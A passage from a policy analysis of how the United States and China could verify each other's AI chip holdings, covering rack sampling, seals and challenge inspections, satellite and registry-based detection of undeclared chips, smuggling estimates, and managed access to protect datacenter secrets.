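Power readings are too crude to replace the count. Fifty empty racks would lower the total by less than 5 megawatts, and ten by less than 1. Normal changes in how busy the chips are could easily exceed that. Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking the operator to run one hall at a time at full load while they read the meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. Wasil and colleagues think coarse energy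 measurements may reveal only large violations.

A host could also hide missing chips from the power meters by running heaters to use up the electricity the chips would have drawn, but inspectors who open racks and count chips are good at noticing that some are missing. Meters are better for detecting large numbers of undeclared chips, which are much harder to hide because they need power and cooling that the declared racks don't account for.

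### Seals, cameras and return visits

A count is accurate only for the day of the visit, so inspectors can leave seals and cameras behind to detect later changes. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Each seal has its own number and shows if someone has opened it.

Datacenters are harder to seal than stores of nuclear material, because technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts. Seals would work best on spare chips, unused halls and doors that staff rarely need. Elsewhere, inspectors could monitor the racks and exits with cameras, though they would probably want to install their own rather than rely on the ones datacenters usually have. They could also check everything that goes in or out. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet monitors could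 weigh vehicles leaving certain factories and in some cases X-ray them. Chips are far smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to look inside boxes as well as trucks.

Return visits matter most when the host gets little warning. Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from the other side may watch the site and inspect anyone or anything leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The plan has a serious flaw, because each inspection needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own site.

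A fixed quota of inspections that need no approval would be better for a first agreement. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If China declared 100 sites and cheated at five of them, 18 random visits would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of the five, by the same formula as for the racks. The inspectors would still have to find the false racks there. American officials would do better to choose some sites based on suspicious satellite images or deliveries and the rest at random.

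Repeated visits also make small samples more useful. If ten racks in the example stayed false, five separate visits with 60 checks each would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, roughly the same as a single visit with 260 checks. The five visits take slightly more work in total, but the host has to keep up the deception for longer.

### Reading the results

Some discrepancies will have innocent explanations. A technician may have replaced a chip after the last update of the register, or somebody may have mistyped a serial number. Suppose inspectors find two false racks in a sample of 60. The best estimate for the whole site would be about 33, but the true number could easily be below ten or above a hundred. They would need a larger sample before accusing anyone.

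Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification and then investigate the particular problem. If that did not settle it, the inspecting side could demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, then demand a temporary shutdown of the computers in question, and finally impose partial penalties. The first three responses fit an agreement without limits on AI. But a shutdown would cost the owner a lot of money, and a government that had promised only to declare its chips truthfully would probably refuse one over a disputed count.

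If chips were missing, the inspecting side would also want to know whether the company or its government was responsible. Baker and colleagues would judge this partly by who reported the discrepancy. A government can be expected to discover missing chips on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so if it says nothing, it may well be involved. This gives governments a reason to audit their own companies and correct the register before a visit.

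If everything matches, the inspectors know roughly how many chips the site holds, what kind they are and where they are. They would need monitoring equipment to learn what the chips are computing. A country could also account for all 72,000 chips at a declared site and keep another 50,000 at a site it never declared. The register still helps investigators look for undeclared chips, because they can compare it with records of how many chips the country made or bought.

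### What inspectors could do today

Counting chips needs no new technology, but governments would need time to organize it. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a register of chips and their owners, and visits to check the number and identity of the chips, would each take less than a year to set up. Joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a datacenter would take less than two years. The paper estimates one to three years for chip identities that a government could not easily fake, and one to five for chips or packaging that reliably show tampering. Some of these measures may require new chips.

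The RAND researchers reach broadly similar conclusions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs the easiest methods to start using, because they need no new technology. They would also have inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from the factory until their destruction. The monitoring devices they discuss would mostly show what chips are doing, and they expect that a determined government could get around these devices until research has advanced much further. The host also has to be confident that any device inspectors leave behind is not spying. The RAND researchers suggest that both countries use the same simple designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. They would have the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. Inspectors would also need rules about what they may see, since a datacenter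 holds many secrets unrelated to the number of chips.

MIRI's time estimates are optimistic. They assume worldwide political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the researchers say they have low confidence in most of them. A modest first agreement would probably have much less support. But it would need only the easiest items on the list, and the two governments could try these at one site in each country before agreeing on the rest. Horinger and New Carlisle would be good candidates because outside analysts have already published estimates for both. Each government could compare those estimates with a real count to judge how far to trust similar estimates for sites it had not visited.

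## How could undeclared AI chips be found?

Investigators can look for undeclared chips in two ways. They can search for a building with power and cooling, which outsiders may notice, or they can look for gaps in the chip factory's sales records. Searching for buildings works fairly well for a site as large as Horinger but badly for one a hundredth of its size. Sales records can cover chips at sites of any size, but they contain errors, and in China's case the errors could hide enough chips to fill more than a dozen sites as large as Horinger.

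### Searching from above

Each government could monitor the other from outside, using means such as satellites and signals intelligence. Arms control specialists call this "national technical means." It needs no permission from the other side, so it could begin before any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing international rivalry over AI, says that satellite images make undeclared datacenters easy to detect.

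*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) study by a trained imagery analyst, is more cautious. It examines a datacenter under construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and one in operation, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

At Ajman, the builder announced on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by the phrase. The images also made its original plan to open by September 2025 look unrealistic. A government could check a rival's declared building schedule in the same way.

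At Colossus, the analyst identified three substations, which connect the site to the power grid. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third looked about as big as the larger one, so the analyst inferred that its capacity was also 150 megawatts, which the utility's later statements broadly confirmed. An estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, with a range of 200 to 500 megawatts compared with a published figure of 300. Photographs from an airplane had shown 35 gas turbines at the site when xAI had permits for 15.

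Satellite images could not show the chips at either site, and in both cases the analyst already knew where to look. FAS warns that even a very large datacenter may be impossible to find without that knowledge, because the building can look like many others. Images help most during construction, when the foundations may show where the racks will stand.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about large sites in *How to Catch a GPU*. They cite an automatic classifier that recognized every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Cooling probably explains the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers that are very unusual for a building that small. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100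 fits in a shipping container.

FAS's warning could still hold despite the classifier's success, because recognizing datacenters in a sample of images is easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of factories and warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

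Thermal images might help, since a running datacenter gives off a lot of heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. Its images could show whether a suspicious building is operating, but many factories are hot too, and FAS leaves the question to future research.

### Electricity and construction

A datacenter's electricity use is high and steady day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records would therefore reveal many large datacenters, along with cryptocurrency miners, cold stores and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

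The larger problem is that investigators need the utility's cooperation. Electricity records would help Beijing find a Chinese company that had failed to declare its chips. They would be much less useful to Washington if Beijing itself were hiding the site, because Beijing could alter the records or build a private power plant.

Construction is hard to hide because it takes months or years and involves trucks, cranes and excavation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers two extreme ways to hide it. It concludes that a datacenter on the seabed could run 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of detecting the construction, but once the site was finished, investigators would depend on underwater microphones and on spotting the maintenance. A datacenter in a mine would be much easier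 to maintain. It might also be easier to find once built, but its construction would be harder to recognize because the builders could pass off the digging as mining. A government worried about hidden datacenters should keep old satellite images, since the best evidence may predate the agreement.

### Insiders, spies and visits

People can reveal a site that satellites miss. A large secret datacenter needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each person who knows the secret has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 92 percent if 500 people know and 22 percent if 50 do. These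 chances would be lower if the government picked loyal staff and watched them closely.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and trace payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for purchases of chips and other datacenter parts, and rates financial intelligence as feasible within a year. It also suggests tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI or chip production. If several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote province, investigators would have a reason to look there. But a government often can't show secret intelligence to others without exposing the source.

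Inspectors can visit a suspect site to confirm whether it contains AI chips, as other evidence may only suggest. This first check takes far less time than a full count, and the host would struggle to remove dozens of heavy racks in a day while the other side watched the gates. However, when inspectors ask to visit one particular mine, the host learns that somebody noticed something there. The inspecting side could protect its sources by also asking to visit places it has no reason to suspect.

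Inspectors have been misled before. In the late 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities and missed a secret weapons program (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The IAEA then began to use all the information it had about a country. In a recent American case involving AI chips, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

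### What a chip registry would contain

All these methods work better if investigators know roughly how many chips they are looking for. A chip registry is meant to provide that number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed an international registry to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of advanced AI chips. It suggested limiting the registry to certain chips or large quantities, to protect private buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed registering each chip at the factory and recording its serial number, owners, location, declared use and transfers.

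In a first agreement, the registry could leave out each chip's declared use. It would need to cover specialized AI chips above an agreed speed, but not gaming cards. The manufacturer would create each chip's entry, each seller would report the next owner, and the datacenter's operator would confirm that the chip had arrived. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a useful rule that the last registered holder is responsible if a chip disappears. This gives every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers.

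The United States has only parts of such a system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of licensed exports. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show what companies have shipped over the years, not what a datacenter holds today. Chips that American companies buy for use in the United States don't appear in export records.

Washington and Beijing could each keep a chip registry and compare the two in stages. They would start with totals. For example, American records of H20 sales to China should match Chinese records of H20 purchases for the same quarter. Then they would compare serial numbers. Every chip that one registry lists as sent to the other country should appear in that country's registry, and no chip should be listed as active in both. Finally, each side would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips.

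Avellar and Grunewald describe a cheap way to do this last step for exported chips. BIS would name a chip and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. In a US–China agreement, Chinese consulates in the United States could receive chips in the same way. If 10 percent of the registered chips had gone elsewhere, 30 random requests would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method can't find chips that nobody registered.

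Comparing two countries' trade statistics can expose possible chip smuggling, even when neither country meant to reveal it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Each country's registry should cover the chips its companies own abroad as well as those on its own territory. Otherwise, a Chinese company could keep a large datacenter in Malaysia without declaring it. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that chip orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, have surged, but that nobody knows how many chips these subsidiaries have bought.

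For chips made in China, Washington would have no seller's records to compare with the Chinese registry. It could instead estimate production from purchases of parts. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. But IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of this memory before American controls took effect. Huawei also used shell companies to buy more than two million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, from TSMC, so TSMC's sales records would have listed the wrong customer.

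### Tools that report a chip's location

A chip could also report where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. With several servers, investigators can narrow the chip's location down to a region.

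Developers have tested a basic location check on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia is building its own software, which is optional for customers and will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 and was still under consideration that September, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

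The tools for checking a chip's location are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But smugglers can get around these tools by delaying a chip's replies, which makes its position less certain, or by using very fast private lines to make it seem closer to a server than it is. They could also take over one of the servers.

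A more basic weakness is that a chip in storage or without an outside connection can't reply. A missing reply shows that something needs explaining, but not where the chip went. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes making new chips stop working unless they regularly prove their location. That would be a much larger demand than a registry, and it wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use. The paper also recommends that small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips, since a few large owners are easier to track than thousands of small ones.

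### Adding up the chips

With enough records, each government can estimate how many chips the other should have and compare this with its declaration:

unexplained remainder = chips made + imports − exports − retirements − declared chips

A government that wanted to hide chips would try to make the remainder look smaller. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to move chips to secret places, such as under-reporting production or pretending to destroy chips. The table applies the same idea to each part of the sum.

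| Figure | How a government could falsify it | How the other side could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Report too few, or use secret machines | Compare with purchases of memory and other parts |
| Imports | Leave out smuggled chips | Compare with the records of sellers and exporting countries |
| Exports | Report sales of chips that never left | Ask the receiving country |
| Retirements | Claim to have destroyed working chips | Watch the destruction |
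| Declared chips | List chips that aren't there | Count a random sample |

Suppose a country has made 1.9 million AI chips, imported 1.4 million, exported 100,000 and retired 200,000. It should have 3 million. If it declares 2.8 million, 200,000 are unexplained.

The other side's estimate of 3.0 million has an error of plus or minus 10 percent, so the true stock could be between 2.7 and 3.3 million chips. The declared total falls within that range, so the country may have declared everything or hidden up to 500,000 chips. It would be premature either to accuse it of hiding chips or to say it had passed the test.

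If better records reduced the error to 5 percent, the true stock would be between 2.85 and 3.15 million, and the country would have at least 50,000 chips to explain. Investigators should start with the least certain figure. If they knew the number of chips made only to within 15 percent, that alone would create an error of 285,000 chips, and more work on exports would do little to narrow the estimate.

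Undeclared chips are harder to find when a country already has many older ones, because a 10 percent error in estimating the existing stock can exceed the number of chips it secretly buys in a year. Once both sides agree on a baseline count, they can concentrate on the chips each country makes and buys afterwards. But records of those later chips won't reveal any that a country hid from the baseline.

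### How well do outsiders know China's stock?

The real uncertainty is much larger than in the example, mainly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up the chips that had left legitimate sales channels according to indictments and press reports. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists had discovered a quarter of the total, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.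 This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

Its second estimate multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each sold. The median was 700,000, with an even wider range. The method builds on earlier work for CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, which found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. The first and second estimates agree fairly well, but they draw on some of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

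Epoch AI says its total for publicly alleged smuggling cases equals about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which puts that legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The table adds smuggled chips to that figure.

| Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
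| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The difference between the lowest and highest totals is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 16 datacenters the size of Horinger. If China declared 1.5 million, American officials couldn't tell from these figures whether it had declared everything or less than 60 percent. The true uncertainty is larger, because the table treats legal and domestic supply as exactly known. US intelligence agencies may have better figures, but outsiders can't check them.

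Beijing would not necessarily hide smuggled chips, because selling them is legal in China. Washington would probably learn more about smuggling from a complete Chinese declaration than from years of investigation. But the owners may fear American penalties, and Beijing may not know all of them, since one seller said companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A first agreement could promise not to punish owners for chips they register by a certain date. It should also let each government correct its baseline during the first year, so that an honest mistake doesn't look like cheating.

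China would have less trouble estimating the American stock, because a few large companies own much of it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. But China would have to rely heavily on records from Nvidia and other companies that the US government can influence. A secret American government project could be harder to detect than a Chinese one if Nvidia supplied it directly.

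### Can investigators really trace 98.5 percent?

The AI Futures Project is much more confident about its own plan. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in giant datacenters, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The plan's joint control of new chips would keep anyone from adding to a hidden stock.

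The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 200 million that the plan assumes the world will have by early 2029. A reader quotes the main result in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the plan's open questions.

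The 98.5 percent figure therefore seems to come from the pessimistic end of the range, so it is more cautious than it sounds. But it refers to the world's chips, and Astral Codex Ten also applies it to China's chips alone. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If China still had that share when the deal began, 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be roughly 15 percent of China's. The United States could then be confident of finding only about 85 percent of China's chips.

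The estimate depends most on its starting conditions, which give China only a year to prepare and assume American policies that would make diversion difficult during that year. Chips smuggled earlier could add to the total, but only by a fairly small amount. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, was about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but it would be only about 0.3 percent of the 200 million that the plan assumes for early 2029. The same chips would matter much more if an agreement were signed sooner, when the world's stock was smaller. On the other hand, the estimate counts only "unambiguous" evidence as detection, and American officials would probably have suspicions about a smaller project.

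In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that the two countries would still have to trust each other's first declarations, and that the plan goes from early prototypes to almost complete accounting in about three years. The AI Futures Project itself says that much of the necessary work has not started or is behind schedule. It also says that it is substantially uncertain about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions about them, and it has asked for more research.

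Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project calculation that, even if 1.5 percent of AI chips stayed hidden, a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The reader who quoted the supplement asked what would stop such a project from rediscovering forbidden algorithms. An AI Futures Project researcher had already argued that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips don't, which is why Plan A restricts new algorithms and lets the supply of supervised chips grow. Marsh's first agreement would restrict neither algorithms nor chips, so the estimate doesn't apply to it.

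## What secrets would inspections expose, and can they be protected?

Foreign inspectors who open racks and follow cooling pipes will also notice things unrelated to the number of chips. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal information to prove that it is complying, and its rival may use that information for other purposes. The tradeoff is worst when the information is very sensitive, when inspectors can't check the relevant facts without also learning other things, and when the rival's spies haven't already uncovered it all.

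Harack and colleagues think someone who walked through a datacenter without instruments would be exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The visitor would see the building's layout, the machines and the connections between them, which is roughly what an inspector comes to check. For trade secrets their view seems right, because a rack looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because the building's layout would be useful to a saboteur.

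### What an inspector could learn

A company loses money if a competitor learns who its customers are. Its country loses part of its lead if a rival country's AI developers learn how to train better models. And a site becomes easier to attack if an enemy learns which electrical transformer or pump it can't run without. The table gives rough ratings of how much each kind of information would matter.

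| What an inspector might learn | Does a chip count require it? | Loss to the company | Help to a rival's AI program | Help to a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types and numbers of chips | Yes | Small | Some | Some |
| Network layout | Only in outline | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Power and cooling equipment | Only its total capacity | Small | Small | Large |
| Names of customers | No | Large | Small | Some |
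| Guards, locks and cameras | No, but inspectors would see some of them | Small | Small | Large |
| Model weights | No | Very large | Very large | Small |
| Research methods and training code | No | Very large | Very large | Small |

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are probably the most valuable thing in a datacenter, because anyone who copies them has the model. But they are fairly easy to protect from an inspector who is only counting chips, since stealing them would require getting into the computers.

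But a visiting inspector might plant a small device in a rack, or learn enough about the network to help hackers later. Lawfare suggests that US regulators should set standards for who may enter datacenters with sensitive AI projects, how operators screen their staff and how they vet hardware. The Commerce Department had drafted a restriction on Chinese equipment in American datacenters, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026.

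Details of power and cooling are harder to protect, because inspectors want to use them to check the chip count. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined the security of American AI datacenters, including their energy supply, their staff and the electronic emissions that can reveal what a machine is doing. It concluded that even the top sites were vulnerable to spying and relatively cheap sabotage, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. China may already know some of the weak points. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, says that American AI datacenters depend on some components from China.

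Inspectors can do their job without learning every detail of a site. They need to know that it has enough cooling for 1,000 racks and not for 2,000, but not which pump has no spare. The operator could let them study the drawings in a locked room, where the drawings would stay.

### Would the United States lose an advantage?

Inspections could lose the United States an advantage even if the agreement restricted nobody. If Chinese inspectors learned how New Carlisle's operators make hundreds of thousands of chips work together, China could build better datacenters. Marsh claims that the first step would not in itself limit the United States strategically, which is true in the sense that American companies could go on building as many datacenters and training as many models as they liked.

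On a related point, Friedman doesn't accept that Plan A's system is "trustless", because each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence. He still thinks managed access to declared civilian datacenters could be worthwhile. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a transparency-only deal mainly helps governments use force with better information. For example, a president who learned that China had far fewer chips than expected might lose interest in limits after deciding that the United States could win a race.

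A chip count would reveal more about China than about the United States, because outsiders know much less about China's stock. Chinese inspectors at New Carlisle would mostly confirm published estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could attribute 1.12 million AI chips to China as a whole but not to particular companies. A Chinese declaration would provide most of that missing breakdown.

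Disclosing serial numbers could harm China even more. If a Chinese register listed smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia's records might show who first bought them, and American investigators could try to shut down the smuggling route. A promise not to punish the chips' Chinese owners would not protect their suppliers.

A government may also fear that a rival will exploit any weakness inspections reveal. Harack and colleagues note that inspections can expose a state that has bluffed about its power. They also cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. But looking weak can also help a country. If Washington found that China was further behind than it had feared, it would have less reason to rush or to sabotage Chinese datacenters. If Beijing found that the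 United States was further ahead than it had thought, it might speed up or steal more. On balance, a chip count would probably hurt China more, since American companies have already advertised much of their strength.

Deeper access would favor China because the United States would lose much of its lead, as Cotra concedes would happen under total research transparency. So Marsh's claim holds up fairly well if inspectors only count chips, but badly if they can read about research.

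Even inspections limited to counting chips would leave the risk of sabotage. The United States has more to lose at a single site, because New Carlisle has more than eight times as much compute as Horinger. Marsh discusses preparing to sabotage a rival's datacenters as a way for the United States to strengthen its position if there is no deal, but worries that these preparations could provoke preventive attacks from China. Inspections would give both countries better information for such attacks. Friedman warns that valuable and fragile sites can tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, so mutual vulnerability might not keep the peace.

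### How managed access works

Arms control negotiators have dealt with this problem before. In an early paper on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Italian institute IAI wrote that many people expected it to pose the greatest risk to confidential information in the history of arms control. The convention's answer was managed access, which means that inspectors can establish the facts they came for while the host hides other things. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure for challenge inspections. Adapted to a datacenter, a visit might go like this:

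1. Each government proposes inspectors, and the other may refuse any of them by name. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have 30 days to reply.
2. When the inspectors arrive, the operator gives them a map and points out equipment and rooms that are sensitive and irrelevant. At most declared chemical sites, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours.
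3. The staff put away papers, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. In a datacenter they would also hide customers' names and hang sheets over network cabinets.
4. The inspectors choose racks at random. Escorts open them, and the inspectors count the chips, using only instruments that both governments have approved. At chemical plants, the host may restrict laboratory tests to whether certain chemicals are present. A test of a chip's speed could likewise give only a pass or a fail.
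5. If the host refuses to show something, it has to make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it isn't hiding a violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.
6. Before they leave, the inspectors delete anything irrelevant. The two sides could go through notes and photographs together, and the instruments could stay in the host country, since a device that has been near the servers might carry data out.

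Opening only a random sample of racks protects secrets as well as saving time. In the example site of 1,000 racks, inspectors would see inside 60, or 6 percent. To have a good chance of finding ten false racks in one visit, they would have to open 260, or 26 percent. Because the inspections are mutual, a government that insists on catching small frauds must also let its rival see inside more of its own racks.

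The chemical rules would need a few changes to work for chips. A challenge team can't include citizens of the country that requested the inspection or the country being inspected, so the United States and China could follow that rule only by hiring inspectors from other countries. The host must open the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and it may have learned the location 12 hours before that, which would give it up to five days to remove chips. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. That makes sense for a chemical weapons plant, but someone could take many AI chips out of a datacenter in the trunk of a car. A datacenter agreement would need a shorter delay and searches of everyone who leaves.

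Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods. Harack and colleagues mention covers, limits on access, and measuring an object from outside instead of looking at it directly. Rivals have sometimes accepted much greater openness. Scher and colleagues point out that under START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and to supply equipment for playing it back.

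Some sites will remain too sensitive for ordinary visits. Scher and colleagues suggest giving foreign inspectors less physical access to these sites and relying more on automated checks. Engineers are also working on hardware that could check how chips are used without revealing the content. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes network taps. The cheapest precaution is to build AI datacenters away from military bases, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends. A government that puts its military computers in the same hall as a commercial cluster will find it much harder to let inspectors in.

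### Getting into private American buildings

An American president can promise China access to the New Carlisle datacenter, but Amazon owns it. Congress dealt with the same problem for chemical companies in a 1998 law, now part of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. Under that law, the government must first ask the owner, operator or occupant for permission, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, the government can ask a judge to authorize the inspection.

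A judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals and that inspectors chose it by the convention's procedures. Some kinds of plants also have a nationwide limit of 20 routine inspections a year. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant and probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Congress could copy these rules for datacenters, but it would first have to make it an offense to leave a large site off the register, because otherwise the government would have no violation to allege. Even then, a satellite image of unusually large cooling towers might not be enough to convince a judge that there is probable cause.

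Until Congress acts, the first visits would probably depend on consent. At New Carlisle, Amazon might agree to a visit when Anthropic, whose models run there, did not. The chemical law provides for facility agreements, which would be useful in such cases. They list the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. Under the U.S. Code, a plant's owner can help prepare for the negotiations over its agreement and usually observe them.

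The law also bars inspectors from examining data on finances, prices, staff or research unless the convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies nearly every team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies needn't worry about letting in their regulators. Samples may not go to laboratories outside the United States. The president can reject an inspector as a risk to national security or the economy, and no court can overturn the decision. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* provision generally exempts business secrets gathered under the convention from freedom-of-information requests.

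Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets can sue the US government for compensation. The company has to present initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed its information, and the government then has to disprove the claim. This could become very expensive with AI, because if a Chinese lab adopted a similar training method a few months after a visit, the US government would struggle to prove that the lab had thought of it independently. The law also imposes sanctions on foreign inspectors and governments that leak secrets, including bans on arms sales and controlled technology. These sanctions would deter China less than most countries, because Washington already refuses to sell it weapons and the most advanced AI chips.

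The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Copying this provision would be dangerous, because an inspection of almost any large AI datacenter could fit that description, and China would surely want the same right. The convention's own text is better because it lets a host take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. A datacenter agreement could let each government exclude a few named sites, as long as it declared how many chips they held and accepted some other check on the number.

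### Chinese secrecy laws

Several Chinese laws could make a visit risky for the people involved. The Law on Guarding State Secrets covers scientific and economic information as well as military secrets. Since a 2023 revision, the Counter-Espionage Law also applies to documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are unclassified. The Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. That could matter if American inspectors came from the agency that enforces export controls.

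These laws wouldn't stop Beijing from admitting inspectors, because Chinese authorities decide what is secret and who may receive it. But a technician at Horinger who answered an American's question could reasonably fear prison, and so could the American who asked it. The agreement should require each government to give staff written permission to discuss listed topics, and should protect inspectors from arrest for doing their work. Otherwise, Chinese staff would probably say as little as possible, and American inspectors would lose one of the easiest ways to clear up an innocent discrepancy.

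### Should inspectors see everything?

Managed access makes sense only if there are secrets worth protecting. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that rivals will steal them anyway. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could look at everything, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also walk around the offices and datacenters and question employees.

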